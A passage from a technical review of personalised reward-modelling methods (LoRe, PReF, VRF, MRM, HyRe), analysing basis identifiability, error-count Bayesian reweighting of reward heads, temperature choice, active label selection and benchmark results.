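In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated people. They built 60 personas, each of which likes a few of ten concepts and dislikes a few others. All the personas judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, which gave 14,400 comparisons, and the test prompts had not appeared in training. The personas disagreed about 37% of the distinct pairs of responses, and a single reward function fitted to all of them scored only 52%.

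| Weights | Basis functions | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, sum to one (LoRe) | 1 | 50.9% |
| Signed | 1 | 89.0% |
| Non-negative, sum to one (LoRe) | 2 | 88.8% |

LoRe does no better than guessing when it learns only one reward function. A second function lets it catch up, because it can learn a function and its exact opposite, then weight the two differently for each user.

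The result confirms the geometric argument, but the test favored signed weights. A single signed function predicts 89% of the choices correctly, even though the personas combine ten concepts. Most of the planted disagreement must therefore be about liking or disliking one overall quality, which a negative weight can capture. The method can also reach high accuracy without recovering what each persona wanted. In a related test that varied how different the personas were, Eldagla and colleagues found that signed weights still matched about half of them to another persona's planted direction.

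Requiring non-negative weights is less restrictive as the basis grows. Two functions with signed weights can produce any direction in a plane. Three functions spaced 120 degrees apart can do the same with non-negative weights, because every direction lies between two of them. In general, K + 1 functions with non-negative weights can produce every ranking that K functions with signed weights can. LoRe therefore needs at most one extra function, provided training arranges the functions well.

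Real people may rarely need a complete reversal. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single signed function to people in Community Alignment, a large collection of human preferences, only 13 of 1,000 user fits came out with a negative total weight. Their method favours that outcome to some extent, because it splits the weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

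The shared part defines the population direction, V w̄, the single reward function that best fits everyone's labels together. A penalty keeps each user's deviation, δ_u, small, so a user with few labels stays close to the population. The split also lets us check any claim of personalisation by setting every δ_u to zero and seeing whether accuracy falls.

The same geometry applies to reweighting fixed heads, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. One of the 100 heads that Lee, Williams and colleagues trained got every comparison about offensive requests wrong. Giving that head a negative weight would make it get all of those comparisons right, but reweighting can only reduce its influence towards zero. Coverage (whether some weighting of the heads can reproduce a user's preferences) therefore depends on having heads that already point in the right direction. Allowing negative weights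 is also risky, because a few careless answers could reverse the rankings of a sound reward function.

### Why a basis function has no meaning by itself

With unconstrained weights, nothing in the data supports assigning a meaning to each function in a learned basis, such as formality to function 1 and brevity to function 2.

Suppose F measures formality, B measures brevity, and a user's reward is 0.8F + 0.2B. If we replace the basis functions F and B with F + B and F − B, the same reward becomes 0.5(F + B) + 0.3(F − B). For a user whose reward is 0.2F + 0.8B, the new weights are 0.5 and −0.3. Every prediction for every user stays the same, so no amount of preference data could favour one basis over the other.

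In general, for any invertible K × K matrix R, replacing V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves each product V w_u unchanged, because R and R⁻¹ cancel. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can give a single column of V any degree of similarity to a named concept without changing any prediction. The data can still identify the full set of reward functions that the basis can produce, each user's complete reward function, and the population direction. An analyst who wants separate axes can compute them from the differences between users' complete reward functions, which gives the same result whichever basis training found.

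The same ambiguity caused a practical problem for Shenfeld and colleagues. Doubling the basis and halving the weights leaves the reward unchanged, so in their experiments one of the two tended to become very large, which hurt later performance. They stabilised the scale by penalising large user weights. This penalty can't determine the axes, because a rotation changes the individual weights without changing their overall size.

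Requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one rules out the example above, where a weight became negative, but it only partly solves the problem. If all users have weights between (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) on F and B, a basis of 0.7F + 0.3B and 0.3F + 0.7B would fit them equally well, again with non-negative weights that sum to one. The labels identify F and B themselves only if some users are close to each extreme, for example caring about formality and hardly anything else.

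Naming a direction is difficult even when the data identify it. To find the direction for a concept, Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differ in that concept, then averaged the differences in their features. They repeated this for six concepts, using the same prompts but a different language model. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 means identical. For "repetition" the similarity was −0.25, which means the directions were partly opposed.

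### Inferring where a new user lies

LoRe and PReF solve a small optimisation problem for each new user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues instead train a network to predict the weights directly from the user's labels. Their method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), also tries to account for uncertainty by representing the user with a normal distribution in each dimension of a 64-dimensional preference space. It derives a single set of weights from these distributions, rather than a probability distribution over the weights.

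An encoder network reads each labelled comparison and outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension. VRF combines the comparisons by weighting each mean by the inverse of its variance, so comparisons with lower variance count for more. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 1, and another a mean of 3 with variance 4, the combined mean is (1 × 1 + 3 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 1.4, and the combined variance is 1 / (1 + ¼) = 0.8.

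The basis has positions in the same space. Each basis function has its own bell curve, and a user's weight on function k falls with the distance between the two curves:

distance² = ( ‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖² ) / 64

In this formula, μ stands for the means and σ for the standard deviations. A softmax turns the distances into weights that are non-negative and sum to one. If the squared distances to two functions are 0.2 and 0.5, the nearer function gets 95% of the weight when the softmax divides the squared distances by 0.1, and 57% when it divides them by 1.

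The training loss also moves predictions closer to 50% when the basis functions give different score differences for a pair of replies. Suppose one of two equally weighted functions scores reply A 3 points above reply B, and the other scores it 1 point below. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing A. The variance between the functions is 4, and VRF's correction reduces the prediction to 65%.

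It is less clear that VRF measures uncertainty about the person. The combined variance above would still be 0.8 if the two comparisons had given means of 1 and 100, so contradictory answers don't widen the curve. Because the encoder processes comparisons one at a time, it can only compensate by giving individual comparisons a large variance. Uncertainty about a user also doesn't automatically even out the weights. If all the basis functions have equally wide curves, the σ term adds the same amount to every distance and the softmax cancels it.

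VRF's practical advantage is speed. Once the backbone has processed the labelled comparisons, VRF finds a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with the 83 to 114 milliseconds that Lee, Kweon and colleagues measured for PAL, LoRe and PReF. The time saved matters for a service with millions of users, but hardly at all for one with a few thousand.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues also tested VRF on simulated users from PersonalLLM, a data set in which ten existing reward models score every reply. Each simulated user is a random mixture of those ten models, so LoRe's low-rank assumption holds by construction. With nine labels per new user and the most diverse population, VRF predicted 95.1% of choices, compared with 90.5% for a single shared reward model and 88.6% for LoRe. Bose and colleagues simulated users the same way but reported 93.3% for LoRe and 86.4% for the shared model. The difference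 may be because they trained on frozen features, while Lee, Kweon and colleagues fine-tuned a whole small language model. So it isn't settled whether LoRe beats a single shared model, even on users who fit its assumption.

VRF's loss includes a term that pushes the basis functions' positions away from each other. In an ablation, removing this term lowered overall accuracy on the simulated users from 95.3% to 91.7%. Lee, Williams and colleagues had warned that such repulsion can make heads diverse but inaccurate, yet it helped here. Their setting differs from VRF's, where the repulsion acts on positions in the preference space and labels grouped by person give the functions real differences between people to specialise in.

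### Learning where to start

Another way to handle scarce labels is to start from good weights and change them only a little. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. In its method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), each user is a task.

MRM splits every training user's labels into a small support set (10%) and a query set (90%). Starting from shared weights w₀, it takes one gradient step on the support set:

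w_u = w₀ − α × (gradient of the user's loss at w₀)

It then measures the loss of the adjusted weights on the query set, and updates w₀ and the basis functions to reduce that loss. Training therefore improves how well the model predicts a user's labels after one step, which is also what matters for a new user. A new user with no labels gets the reward defined by w₀, which plays much the same role as the population direction.

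Cai and colleagues use only two basis functions and small learning rates of 0.001 or 0.005. They say they use Adam for both training loops. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If their description is literally correct, each of the two weights can only go up or down by a fixed amount, which leaves four possible user profiles. The basis functions could learn to produce scores large enough for these small shifts to matter, but much of what MRM offers a new user probably comes from the shared starting point.

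MRM also gives more weight to people whose choices it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's query loss L by sigmoid((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold within the current batch and γ sets how gradually the multiplier rises with the loss. With τ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, users with losses of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 get multipliers of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.73, so the multiplier for the largest loss is about twice the multiplier for the smallest.

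The aim is sensible, but a high loss has two possible causes. The user may have a consistent preference that the basis doesn't yet capture, or may have answered carelessly, in which case the extra weight trains the model on noise. Cai and colleagues describe hard-to-learn users as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". The loss can't distinguish the two cases, although asking users the same question more than once could. Their default batch also contains only two users, so the "hard" user is often an ordinary person whose loss is higher than the other user's.

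### How this differs from a posterior over fixed heads

HyRe, the reweighting method of Lee, Williams and colleagues, computes a posterior over the 100 trained heads. This posterior is a set of weights that reflects how well each head predicts the new user's labels.

| Method | What the new user's labels determine | Numbers per user | Gradient steps for a new user | Labels needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
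| LoRe | Mixture of basis functions | 2 to 50 | Many | Grouped by person |
| PAL | Mixture of prototype points | 2 to 50 in Bose and colleagues' tests | Many | Grouped by person |
| PReF | Signed mixture of basis functions | One per basis function | Refit after each answer | Grouped by person, with several people per comparison |
| VRF | Position in a preference space, then a mixture | 128 for the position, 8 or 12 weights | None | Grouped by person |
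| MRM | Small change from shared starting weights | 2 | One | Grouped by person |
| HyRe | Plausibility of each fixed head | 100 | None | Pooled |

HyRe has the most weights but does the least fitting. If LoRe or PReF had 100 freely adjustable basis functions and eight labels, some combination would almost certainly reproduce all eight labels by chance. HyRe computes its posterior by scoring each head separately, without searching for a combination that fits, so it can use many heads without overfitting in this way. A single head could still match all eight labels by chance.

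The two kinds of weight also mean different things. Basis weights of 0.5 on formality and 0.5 on brevity describe someone who cares about both, whereas a posterior of 0.5 on a formality head and 0.5 on a brevity head describes uncertainty about which head is right. With these weights, the predictions are the same if the model averages the heads' scores, but they diverge as labels accumulate. The basis weights of someone who cares about both qualities stay roughly equal, while an ordinary Bayesian posterior over the two heads eventually gives nearly all its weight to whichever head predicts slightly better, and so ignores one of the things the person wants. With 100 varied heads, one may happen to combine both qualities, but nothing in the training of HyRe's heads ensures it.

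There is a strong case for using grouped labels where they exist, because they show which differences between people persist. Grouping requires only a code that links each person's answers, not names, although Cai and colleagues warn that a model might reveal private information even after developers remove the identifiers. Many existing data sets lack such a code, so HyRe can train on them but LoRe can't.

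A developer could also combine the approaches by learning a basis from grouped labels, treating the training users' fitted reward functions as fixed heads, and computing a posterior over those heads for each new user. Each head would then represent the estimated tastes of an actual person, and the new user's labels would only be needed to identify which training users have similar tastes.

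## Updating the weights of the heads from a few labels

HyRe's heads are fixed before a new user arrives. The user's labels change only the weight of each head in the average, based solely on how many of the labelled comparisons each head gets wrong.

### The rule

Lee, Williams and colleagues start with equal weights, so each of 100 heads has a weight of 0.01. HyRe takes a comparison from an unlabelled pool and asks the user which response they prefer. Any head that scored the other response higher gets one error. HyRe recalculates the weights after every answer and stops when it runs out of labels to ask for. If head k has made errors_k errors so far, its weight is

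w_k ∝ exp(−errors_k / τ)

HyRe then divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to one. The temperature τ sets how sharply errors reduce a head's weight. At the default of τ = 1, each extra error divides a head's weight by about 2.72 relative to the others.

Suppose four heads make 0, 1, 2 and 4 errors on five labels:

| Errors on five labels | exp(−errors) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.657 |
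| 1 | 0.368 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

Suppose these heads score reply A above reply B by 1, −2, 0.5 and −3 points on a new comparison. The equal-weight average is −0.875, which favours B. The reweighted average is about +0.18, which narrowly favours A. The margin is small because the second head's score difference is twice as large as the first's, offsetting much of its lower weight. HyRe averages scores, so a head's influence depends on the scale of its scores as well as its weight, but the error count does not depend on scale.

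The rule uses the number of errors rather than the error rate, so the weights become more uneven as labels accumulate. On average, a head that is wrong 20% of the time makes one fewer error than a head that is wrong 40% of the time after five labels, and ten fewer after fifty. With these differences, the ratio of their weights grows from about 2.7 to about 22,000.

### How much noise the rule allows for

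The same weights follow from an ordinary Bayesian model. Assume that exactly one head is right about the user, and that each label contradicts this head with probability ε, independently of the other labels. If head k is the right one, the probability of the n observed labels is

ε^errors_k × (1 − ε)^(n − errors_k) = (1 − ε)^n × (ε / (1 − ε))^errors_k

The factor (1 − ε)^n is the same for every head and cancels. If all heads were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives weights proportional to (ε / (1 − ε))^errors_k. This is HyRe's rule when

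ln((1 − ε) / ε) = 1/τ

With HyRe's default of τ = 1, ε is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. The default therefore suits a user whose labels disagree with even the right head about that often.

ε can be this large even if the user is careful, because it has to cover both the user's mistakes and any difference between the user's taste and the best available head's.

This update is older than HyRe. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) studies how to use noisy answers to find the one correct function in a finite list. Each answer multiplies a function's weight by 1 − β if the function agrees with the answer and by β if it doesn't, so HyRe at τ = 1 is the same update with β ≈ 0.27. The paper proves that the expected odds against the correct function never rise if the assumed noise β is at least as high as the true noise α.

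Assuming too little noise is worse than assuming too much. For example, suppose the true noise is 10%, and a wrong head and the right head disagree about a comparison. At τ = 1, the label divides the odds in favour of the wrong head by 2.72 nine times in ten, and multiplies them by 2.72 one time in ten. On average, this multiplies the odds by 0.9/2.72 + 0.1 × 2.72 ≈ 0.60, so they fall. At τ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 instead of 2.72, and the odds are multiplied by about 2,200 on average. Most of the time the wrong head's weight falls almost to zero, but one bad label is enough to do the same to the right head.

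The average multiplier is smallest when β/(1 − β) equals the square root of α/(1 − α). For 10% true noise, the best assumed rate by this measure is 25%, or τ ≈ 0.91. Setting τ = 1, which assumes a rate of 27%, is best if the true rate is about 12%. So τ = 1 can be a sensible setting even if nobody believes that 27% of the labels are wrong.

### What changing the temperature does

Lee, Williams and colleagues varied the temperature for a 100-head reward model, averaging accuracy over ten subsets of RewardBench. The table adds the noise rate that corresponds to each temperature:

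| τ | Factor per extra error | Equivalent noise ε | 1 label | 5 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 10⁴³ | practically 0 | 92.88% | 93.06% | 92.90% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.005% | 92.85% | 92.97% | 93.09% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 11.9% | 92.79% | 93.12% | 93.54% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 26.9% | 92.73% | 93.12% | 93.72% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 37.8% | 92.56% | 92.97% | 93.50% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 47.5% | 92.40% | 92.56% | 92.85% |

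At τ = 0.01, going from one label to 20 adds only 0.02 points. At τ = 1 it adds about one point.

The noise model explains the pattern fairly well. With a single label, a very low temperature removes the heads that got it wrong and weights the rest equally. This does no harm because the result is still an average over many heads. With 20 labels, only the heads tied for the fewest errors keep any real weight, and a head that is better overall but made one more error gets almost none. At τ = 10, a head with five more errors than another still gets about 60% as much weight, so the labels barely matter.

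Low temperatures may also do badly because they keep fewer heads in the average, so fewer of the heads' individual errors cancel out. This would hurt even if every label were correct. The experiment can't separate this explanation from label noise.

It also doesn't single out τ = 1. The reported 95% intervals are about ±0.3 points, and the results for 0.5, 1 and 2 at 20 labels are too close to rank with confidence, so any value in that range seems fine on this benchmark. A user whose labels are more erratic than a benchmark's would presumably need a higher temperature.

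### How little five labels settle

Suppose that one of 100 heads makes no errors on five labels and the other 99 each make two. The perfect head's weight is

1 / (1 + 99 × e⁻²) ≈ 0.07

After five labels, the leading head has only 7% of the weight, though this is more than any other head has. If the error rates stay the same, its weight rises to 36% after ten labels, 80% after 15 and 97% after 20. The head therefore needs about 12 labels to reach half the weight, even if its advantage looks decisive after five.

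This caution is justified, because a perfect record on five labels can easily be luck. A head that guesses at random matches all five with probability 1/32. If 100 independent heads all guessed, the chance that at least one had a perfect record would be

1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

On average, about three of them would. With ten labels the chance falls to 9%, and with 20 it is about one in 10,000.

Choosing between good heads is still hard with five labels, even though real heads aren't independent and don't guess at random. A head that agrees with the user 85% of the time has a 44% chance of getting all five labels right, compared with 77% for a head that agrees 95% of the time. Over five labels, the weaker head makes on average half an error more than the stronger one.

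Five labels are much better at ruling out bad heads than at identifying the best one. A head that gets four of them wrong has about 1/55 of the weight of a head that gets all five right. Some heads in the reward models of Lee, Williams and colleagues get most comparisons in a subset wrong, so even a few labels can raise accuracy without identifying the best head.

### Generalised Bayesian updating

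Lee, Williams and colleagues justify their rule differently, through a framework for updating beliefs without a probability model of the data. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) starts from a loss function, which measures how badly each candidate fits the data. It treats choosing a new belief distribution as a decision that balances fit to the data against closeness to the old beliefs.

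For HyRe's heads, this means choosing weights q that minimise

Σ q_k × errors_k + τ × Σ q_k × ln(q_k / π_k)

π_k is head k's starting weight. The first sum is the weighted average of the heads' error counts. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the weights equal their starting values and grows as they move away from them. The solution is q_k ∝ π_k × exp(−errors_k/τ), which is HyRe's rule when the starting weights are equal.

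For the four heads with 0, 1, 2 and 4 errors, keeping equal weights gives a total of 1.75, all of it from errors. Putting all the weight on the perfect head gives 1.39, all of it from the penalty. HyRe's weights give about 0.97, with 0.47 from errors and 0.50 from the penalty. Without the penalty, putting all the weight on the head with the fewest errors would always give the lowest total.

The framework's central requirement is coherence, meaning that the same labels must produce the same weights whether they arrive together or one at a time. Many plausible rules fail this test, such as multiplying a head's weight by 1/(1 + errors). Two errors in one batch would multiply the weight by 1/3, but one error in each of two batches would multiply it by 1/2 twice, giving 1/4. Multiplying by exp(−errors/τ) meets the requirement because exp(−1/τ) × exp(−1/τ) = exp(−2/τ).

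### Is it the only coherent update?

Lee, Williams and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that a few elementary requirements of rationality make their rule the only coherent way to turn losses into new beliefs.

The uniqueness proof assumes a good deal of structure. Bissiri and colleagues assume that the quantity to minimise is the average loss of the individual candidates plus a penalty for departing from the prior. For HyRe, this means that the data term uses the errors of individual heads rather than the error of their weighted average. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) adds the conditions that the losses add up across data, that the minimum is unique, and that the penalty is a g-divergence, which is built from the ratio of new to old weights. The update must also be coherent for every prior, parameter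 space, loss and data set. Under those conditions, the penalty has to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) derive the same form by a related argument that also restricts the penalty to a family of this kind. One of their axioms, separability, says that if a problem splits into two independent parts, the best weights for the whole must be the product of the best weights for each part. A list of 100 heads has no such parts, so the axiom constrains HyRe only if we require the same rule for every problem.

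These assumptions are reasonable, and coherence is useful when labels arrive one at a time. But it wouldn't obviously be irrational for a developer to reject one of the assumptions.

More importantly for HyRe, the theorem doesn't determine the temperature τ. Multiplying every loss by a positive constant leaves the rule coherent, so each τ above zero gives a different coherent update. Depending on τ, the weights can range from nearly equal to almost entirely concentrated on the heads with the fewest errors. Bissiri and colleagues devote a section to ways of setting the scale but don't recommend one over the others.

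Bissiri and colleagues' most automatic proposal sets the scale by matching the expected loss from one observation to the expected loss from the prior. It fails here because equal starting weights make the prior loss zero, so the labels would have no influence, and they advise against using it with a uniform prior. Another proposal is to set the scale by deciding how strongly a particular result should change one's beliefs. Somebody who thinks one fewer error should make a head ten times as plausible would set 1/τ = ln 10, or τ ≈ 0.43. The default makes it 2.7 times as plausible. Cross-validation, another common approach, would need more labels than a new user provides, though a developer could run it on earlier users.

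The theorem also doesn't determine which loss to use. An update based on any other additive loss is just as coherent as one that counts errors, but it can give very different weights.

### Counting errors is itself a probability model

The loss determines whether the updated weights are beliefs in the ordinary sense. McAlinn and Takanashi distinguish two kinds of posterior. A belief posterior follows from a probability model of the data, while a decision posterior is a set of weights chosen to do well on a stated loss. They prove that a loss-based update is an ordinary Bayesian update only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and any term that is the same for every candidate.

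They also give a test, which is to add up exp(−loss/τ) over all possible observations and check whether the total is the same for every candidate. A comparison has two possible labels. The one that agrees with a given head contributes 1, and the other contributes exp(−1/τ). The total is 1 + exp(−1/τ) for every head, so HyRe passes at any temperature. Dividing each contribution by this total gives back the noise model, which at τ = 1 assigns 73% probability to the label that agrees with the head and 27% to the other.

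For preference labels, HyRe doesn't really need the generalised framework, because its weights are ordinary Bayesian beliefs if we assume that exactly one head is right and that every label has the same chance of contradicting it. Probably nobody believes these assumptions literally, since a close comparison is surely easier to get wrong than an obvious one. It may be more honest to read the weights as a decision rule, with the temperature as a setting to tune and report.

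### Why counting errors beat cross-entropy

An alternative is to use the Bradley–Terry loss from training, also called cross-entropy, which accounts for how confident a head was. The loss is close to zero when a head gets the label right by a wide margin, and about as large as the margin when it gets the label wrong by a wide margin.

Lee, Williams and colleagues compared the two losses on three RewardBench tasks:

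| Task | Equal weights | Cross-entropy, 1 label | Cross-entropy, 10 labels | Error count, 1 label | Error count, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotAnswer | 58.6% | 62.5% | 62.3% | 60.8% | 71.3% |
| XSTest, should respond | 82.8% | 85.8% | 87.5% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Refusals | 88.9% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 90.0% | 95.2% |

With one label, cross-entropy does as well as the error count or better, but it mostly stops improving after that. On DoNotAnswer, it is 9 points behind with ten labels. The error-count results vary more there, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points against 1.7 for cross-entropy, but the 9-point gap is still large.

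Lee, Williams and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy having no upper limit. Suppose a head gets nine labels right and one wrong, each by a margin of 10 points. Its total loss is about 10, nearly all from the one mistake. A second head scores every pair almost equally and gets five of the ten right, for a total loss of 10 × 0.693 = 6.93. Cross-entropy gives the second head about 21 times as much weight as the first, although the second head is no more accurate than chance. Counting errors instead gives the first head about 55 times as much weight as the second.

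These models probably produce large score differences, because Lee, Williams and colleagues used a prior scale of 100 in the preference experiments. When the heads are this confident, cross-entropy may behave much like an error count at a very low temperature. The results fit this, since low temperatures also did well with one label and improved little with more labels.

Lee, Williams and colleagues take the result as support for non-differentiable measures over likelihood-based updates. I think this is the wrong reading, because counting errors is also a likelihood-based update. The result compares a likelihood that limits the loss from one label with one that doesn't. The paper doesn't report cross-entropy at a higher temperature or with a cap on the loss. A capped version could keep some information about confidence. For example, allowing a 5% chance that any label is a coin flip would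 limit the loss from one label to about 3.7. Until somebody tests such a version, the evidence favours a bounded loss more than it favours ignoring confidence.

### The best head and the best mixture

The noise model assumes that a single head is right, but the reward used for a user is a weighted average of the heads. The best weighted average can predict better than any single head in it, and the update doesn't optimize for that average.

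Suppose three heads agree with a user on 72%, 70% and 70% of comparisons, make their errors independently, and always score the two responses the same distance apart. With equal weights, the average follows the majority, which is right 79% of the time. At τ = 1, a head that has made one fewer error on the labels than each of the others gets 58% of the weight. That is enough to decide every comparison, so accuracy drops to that head's 70% or 72%. As more labels arrive, the 72% head eventually gets nearly all the weight, and accuracy is 7 points lower than it was with no labels.

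With 100 heads the weights shift more gradually, but they still end up on the best head, or on the best heads if several tie. Lee, Williams and colleagues present this concentration as a reason to trust the rule. It helps when one head is much better than the rest but hurts when several decent heads make different mistakes.

The notation in the HyRe paper presents the Bayesian update as a belief about w, the whole list of weights, which would mean scoring each possible mixture by the mixture's own errors. The algorithm is simpler because it scores each head alone and uses the resulting beliefs as the mixture weights. The two are the same only if the candidates are restricted to mixtures that put all the weight on one head. Searching over mixtures of several heads would bring back the overfitting that HyRe avoids by scoring heads one at a time.

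Lee, Williams and colleagues used the test answers to find the best single head and the best weights for mixing the heads. For reward models built on three existing models, the best head scored 88.6%, 91.8% and 96.4% on RewardBench, and the best weights scored 90.0%, 93.1% and 97.2%, a gain of 0.8 to 1.4 points. Some of this gain must come from having more freedom to fit the test set, so the gain that a user's labels could capture is smaller.

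### How far the weights concentrate in practice

After 20 labels the weights are still far from settling on one head. Lee, Williams and colleagues measure this with the effective number of heads:

K_eff = exp(−Σ w_k × ln w_k)

The exponential of the entropy of the weights equals 100 if all 100 heads have the same weight and 1 if a single head has all the weight. For weights of 0.657, 0.242, 0.089 and 0.012, it is about 2.4.

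Across 21 subsets of RewardBench, the effective number of heads after 20 labels averaged 43 out of 100, meaning that the weights were as spread out as if 43 heads shared them equally. More than 43 heads can still contribute, since their actual weights can be unequal.

The effective number varied widely between subsets. On C++ coding problems it was 76, and the largest weight was 0.015, only 1.5 times the starting weight. On a set of hand-written adversarial comparisons from LLMBar, a benchmark for following instructions, it was 21.5, and one head had 24% of the weight. The effective number was generally lower where the heads disagreed more. This is partly automatic, because heads that give the same answers make the same errors and keep equal weights. Lee, Williams and colleagues report that accuracy rose most on the subsets with a low effective number.

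The number of heads matters too. They drew smaller sets from the 100 trained heads and measured average accuracy on ten subsets:

| Heads | No labels | 5 labels | 20 labels | Gain from 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.94% | 90.93% | 90.89% | 0.95 points |
| 10 | 91.13% | 92.10% | 92.08% | 0.95 points |
| 25 | 92.20% | 92.79% | 93.03% | 0.83 points |
| 50 | 92.33% | 92.96% | 93.41% | 1.08 points |
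| 100 | 92.40% | 93.08% | 93.67% | 1.27 points |

Going from 5 to 100 heads adds about 2.5 points with no labels and about 2.8 points with 20 labels. Most of the benefit of extra heads on this benchmark therefore comes from ordinary averaging, and only about 0.3 points come from having more heads to reweight using the labels. Extra heads might help users with unusual preferences more, since a larger set is more likely to contain a head that suits them.

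Adding heads also gives bad heads more chances to look good, but the number of extra labels needed to correct for this grows slowly. In *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, the number of labels needed to find the correct function grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the paper's most favourable geometry, with 10% true noise and 27% assumed noise, the bound guarantees 95% confidence among 100 heads after 77 well-chosen labels. The bound is conservative, but 77 is far more than five. Doubling the number of heads adds seven labels.

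### Which comparisons to ask about

A comparison on which all the heads agree does not change their weights. If they are all right, no weight shrinks. If they are all wrong, every weight shrinks by the same factor, and dividing by the sum restores the old weights.

Under the noise model, the most useful comparison to label is one where the heads favouring A and the heads favouring B have equal total weight. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* uses this rule. If labels were always correct and every comparison split the remaining heads evenly, seven labels would be enough to find the right head among 100. But at the 27% noise that corresponds to τ = 1, each label provides at most 0.16 bits of information. Finding the right head takes 6.6 bits, so it requires at least 41 labels on average.

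Asking the same question several times and eliminating the heads that contradict the majority answer would also work, but its guarantee requires more labels than the guarantee for adjusting the weights gradually, by at least a logarithmic factor.

Lee, Williams and colleagues test two other criteria. Each uses H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the entropy of a prediction, which is highest at p = ½. If head k gives reply A a probability p_k of being preferred, the criteria are:

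- entropy: H(Σ w_k p_k)
- BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement): H(Σ w_k p_k) − Σ w_k H(p_k)

HyRe recalculates the chosen criterion after each label and asks about the comparison with the highest value.

Entropy and BALD can differ a lot. If every head gives A a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69, the maximum, and BALD is zero. If heads with half the total weight give A 95% and the rest give it 5%, the entropy is again 0.69, but BALD is 0.49. The entropy criterion can't distinguish a comparison where every head predicts close to 50% from one where the heads make confident, opposite predictions, so it may keep selecting comparisons of the first kind.

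BALD seems the better choice, but it doesn't quite match HyRe's update. BALD uses the heads' probabilities, while the update only counts their errors. BALD treats a head at 51% and a head at 49% as nearly identical, yet a label counts as a full error for one of them and no error for the other. The criterion that matches the update is to choose the comparison that splits the total weight most evenly between heads favouring A and heads favouring B, which Lee, Williams and colleagues don't test.

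Their results on RewardBench show small gains over random choice:

| Method | No labels | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels | 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.4% | 85.3% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Entropy | 84.4% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| BALD | 84.4% | 84.3% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 89.0% |

With one label, both criteria do worse than random choice. With 20 labels, both are 0.6 points ahead, and random choice would need roughly 34 labels to match them. With 40 labels, entropy is about a point ahead of random choice and BALD only 0.2 points. The table has no error bars, so the order of the two criteria may be due to chance. If entropy is better here, one reason could be that the benchmark marks one response in each pair as correct, so few labels are wasted on pairs with no clear preference. Real users probably have more of these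 pairs.

Shenfeld and colleagues also choose questions actively in PReF, where the answers determine a user's weights on shared reward functions. There is less reason to do this in HyRe, because random choice gets most of the gain and lets a developer use labels that a person has already given.

Choosing comparisons also carries a risk when no head is exactly right. The chosen comparisons are unusually contentious, so the head with the fewest errors on them may not be the best head for the user's ordinary requests. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* proposes a safeguard that uses a third of the n labels on chosen comparisons and a third on random ones, and picks the best head on each set. It uses the last third on comparisons where those two heads disagree, and keeps the head with fewer errors there. The expected error rate is then at most √(3/n) above that of the better of the two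 heads, whatever the user is like. With 40 labels that margin is 27 percentage points, so the bound offers little reassurance when only a handful of labels are available.

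## What reweighting gained in benchmark tests

Reweighting HyRe's heads with ten labels from each test category raises its accuracy on RewardBench by one to three points over equal weights. Lee, Williams and colleagues first posted their tests in 2024 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They present the tests as personalisation, although none of the targets is an individual person.

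### Who the target users are

The preference tests use 32 target data sets from four collections:

| Collection | What one target represents | Where the preferences come from |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | A task category, such as Java code or refusing offensive requests | A benchmark's fixed answers |
| Elix | A reader with a given level of education | Synthetic users |
| PERSONA | One invented person | Synthetic users |
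| Anthropic HH | Helpfulness or harmlessness | Many human labellers, pooled |

PERSONA is the benchmark that comes closest to personalisation. It contains 1,000 invented people with 200 comparisons each, and Lee, Williams and colleagues used ten of these people, aged from 1 to 75. The youngest is a toddler, who couldn't say which chatbot reply he prefers, so his labels are a guess at what he would choose. The adults' labels are easier to believe, but they are still based on written descriptions, which probably makes them more consistent than real people's choices.

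Anthropic HH has human labels, but each target pools the choices of many people judging the same quality. A head that fits the helpfulness labels therefore reflects a shared instruction and may not match any one person's taste.

Lee, Williams and colleagues report that, in all four collections, the equal-weight ensemble starts below the original reward model and HyRe overtakes the best fixed 2B model within one to five labels per target. They show the Elix and PERSONA results as curves. RewardBench has the most detailed figures, so the claim is easiest to check there.

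### The RewardBench scores

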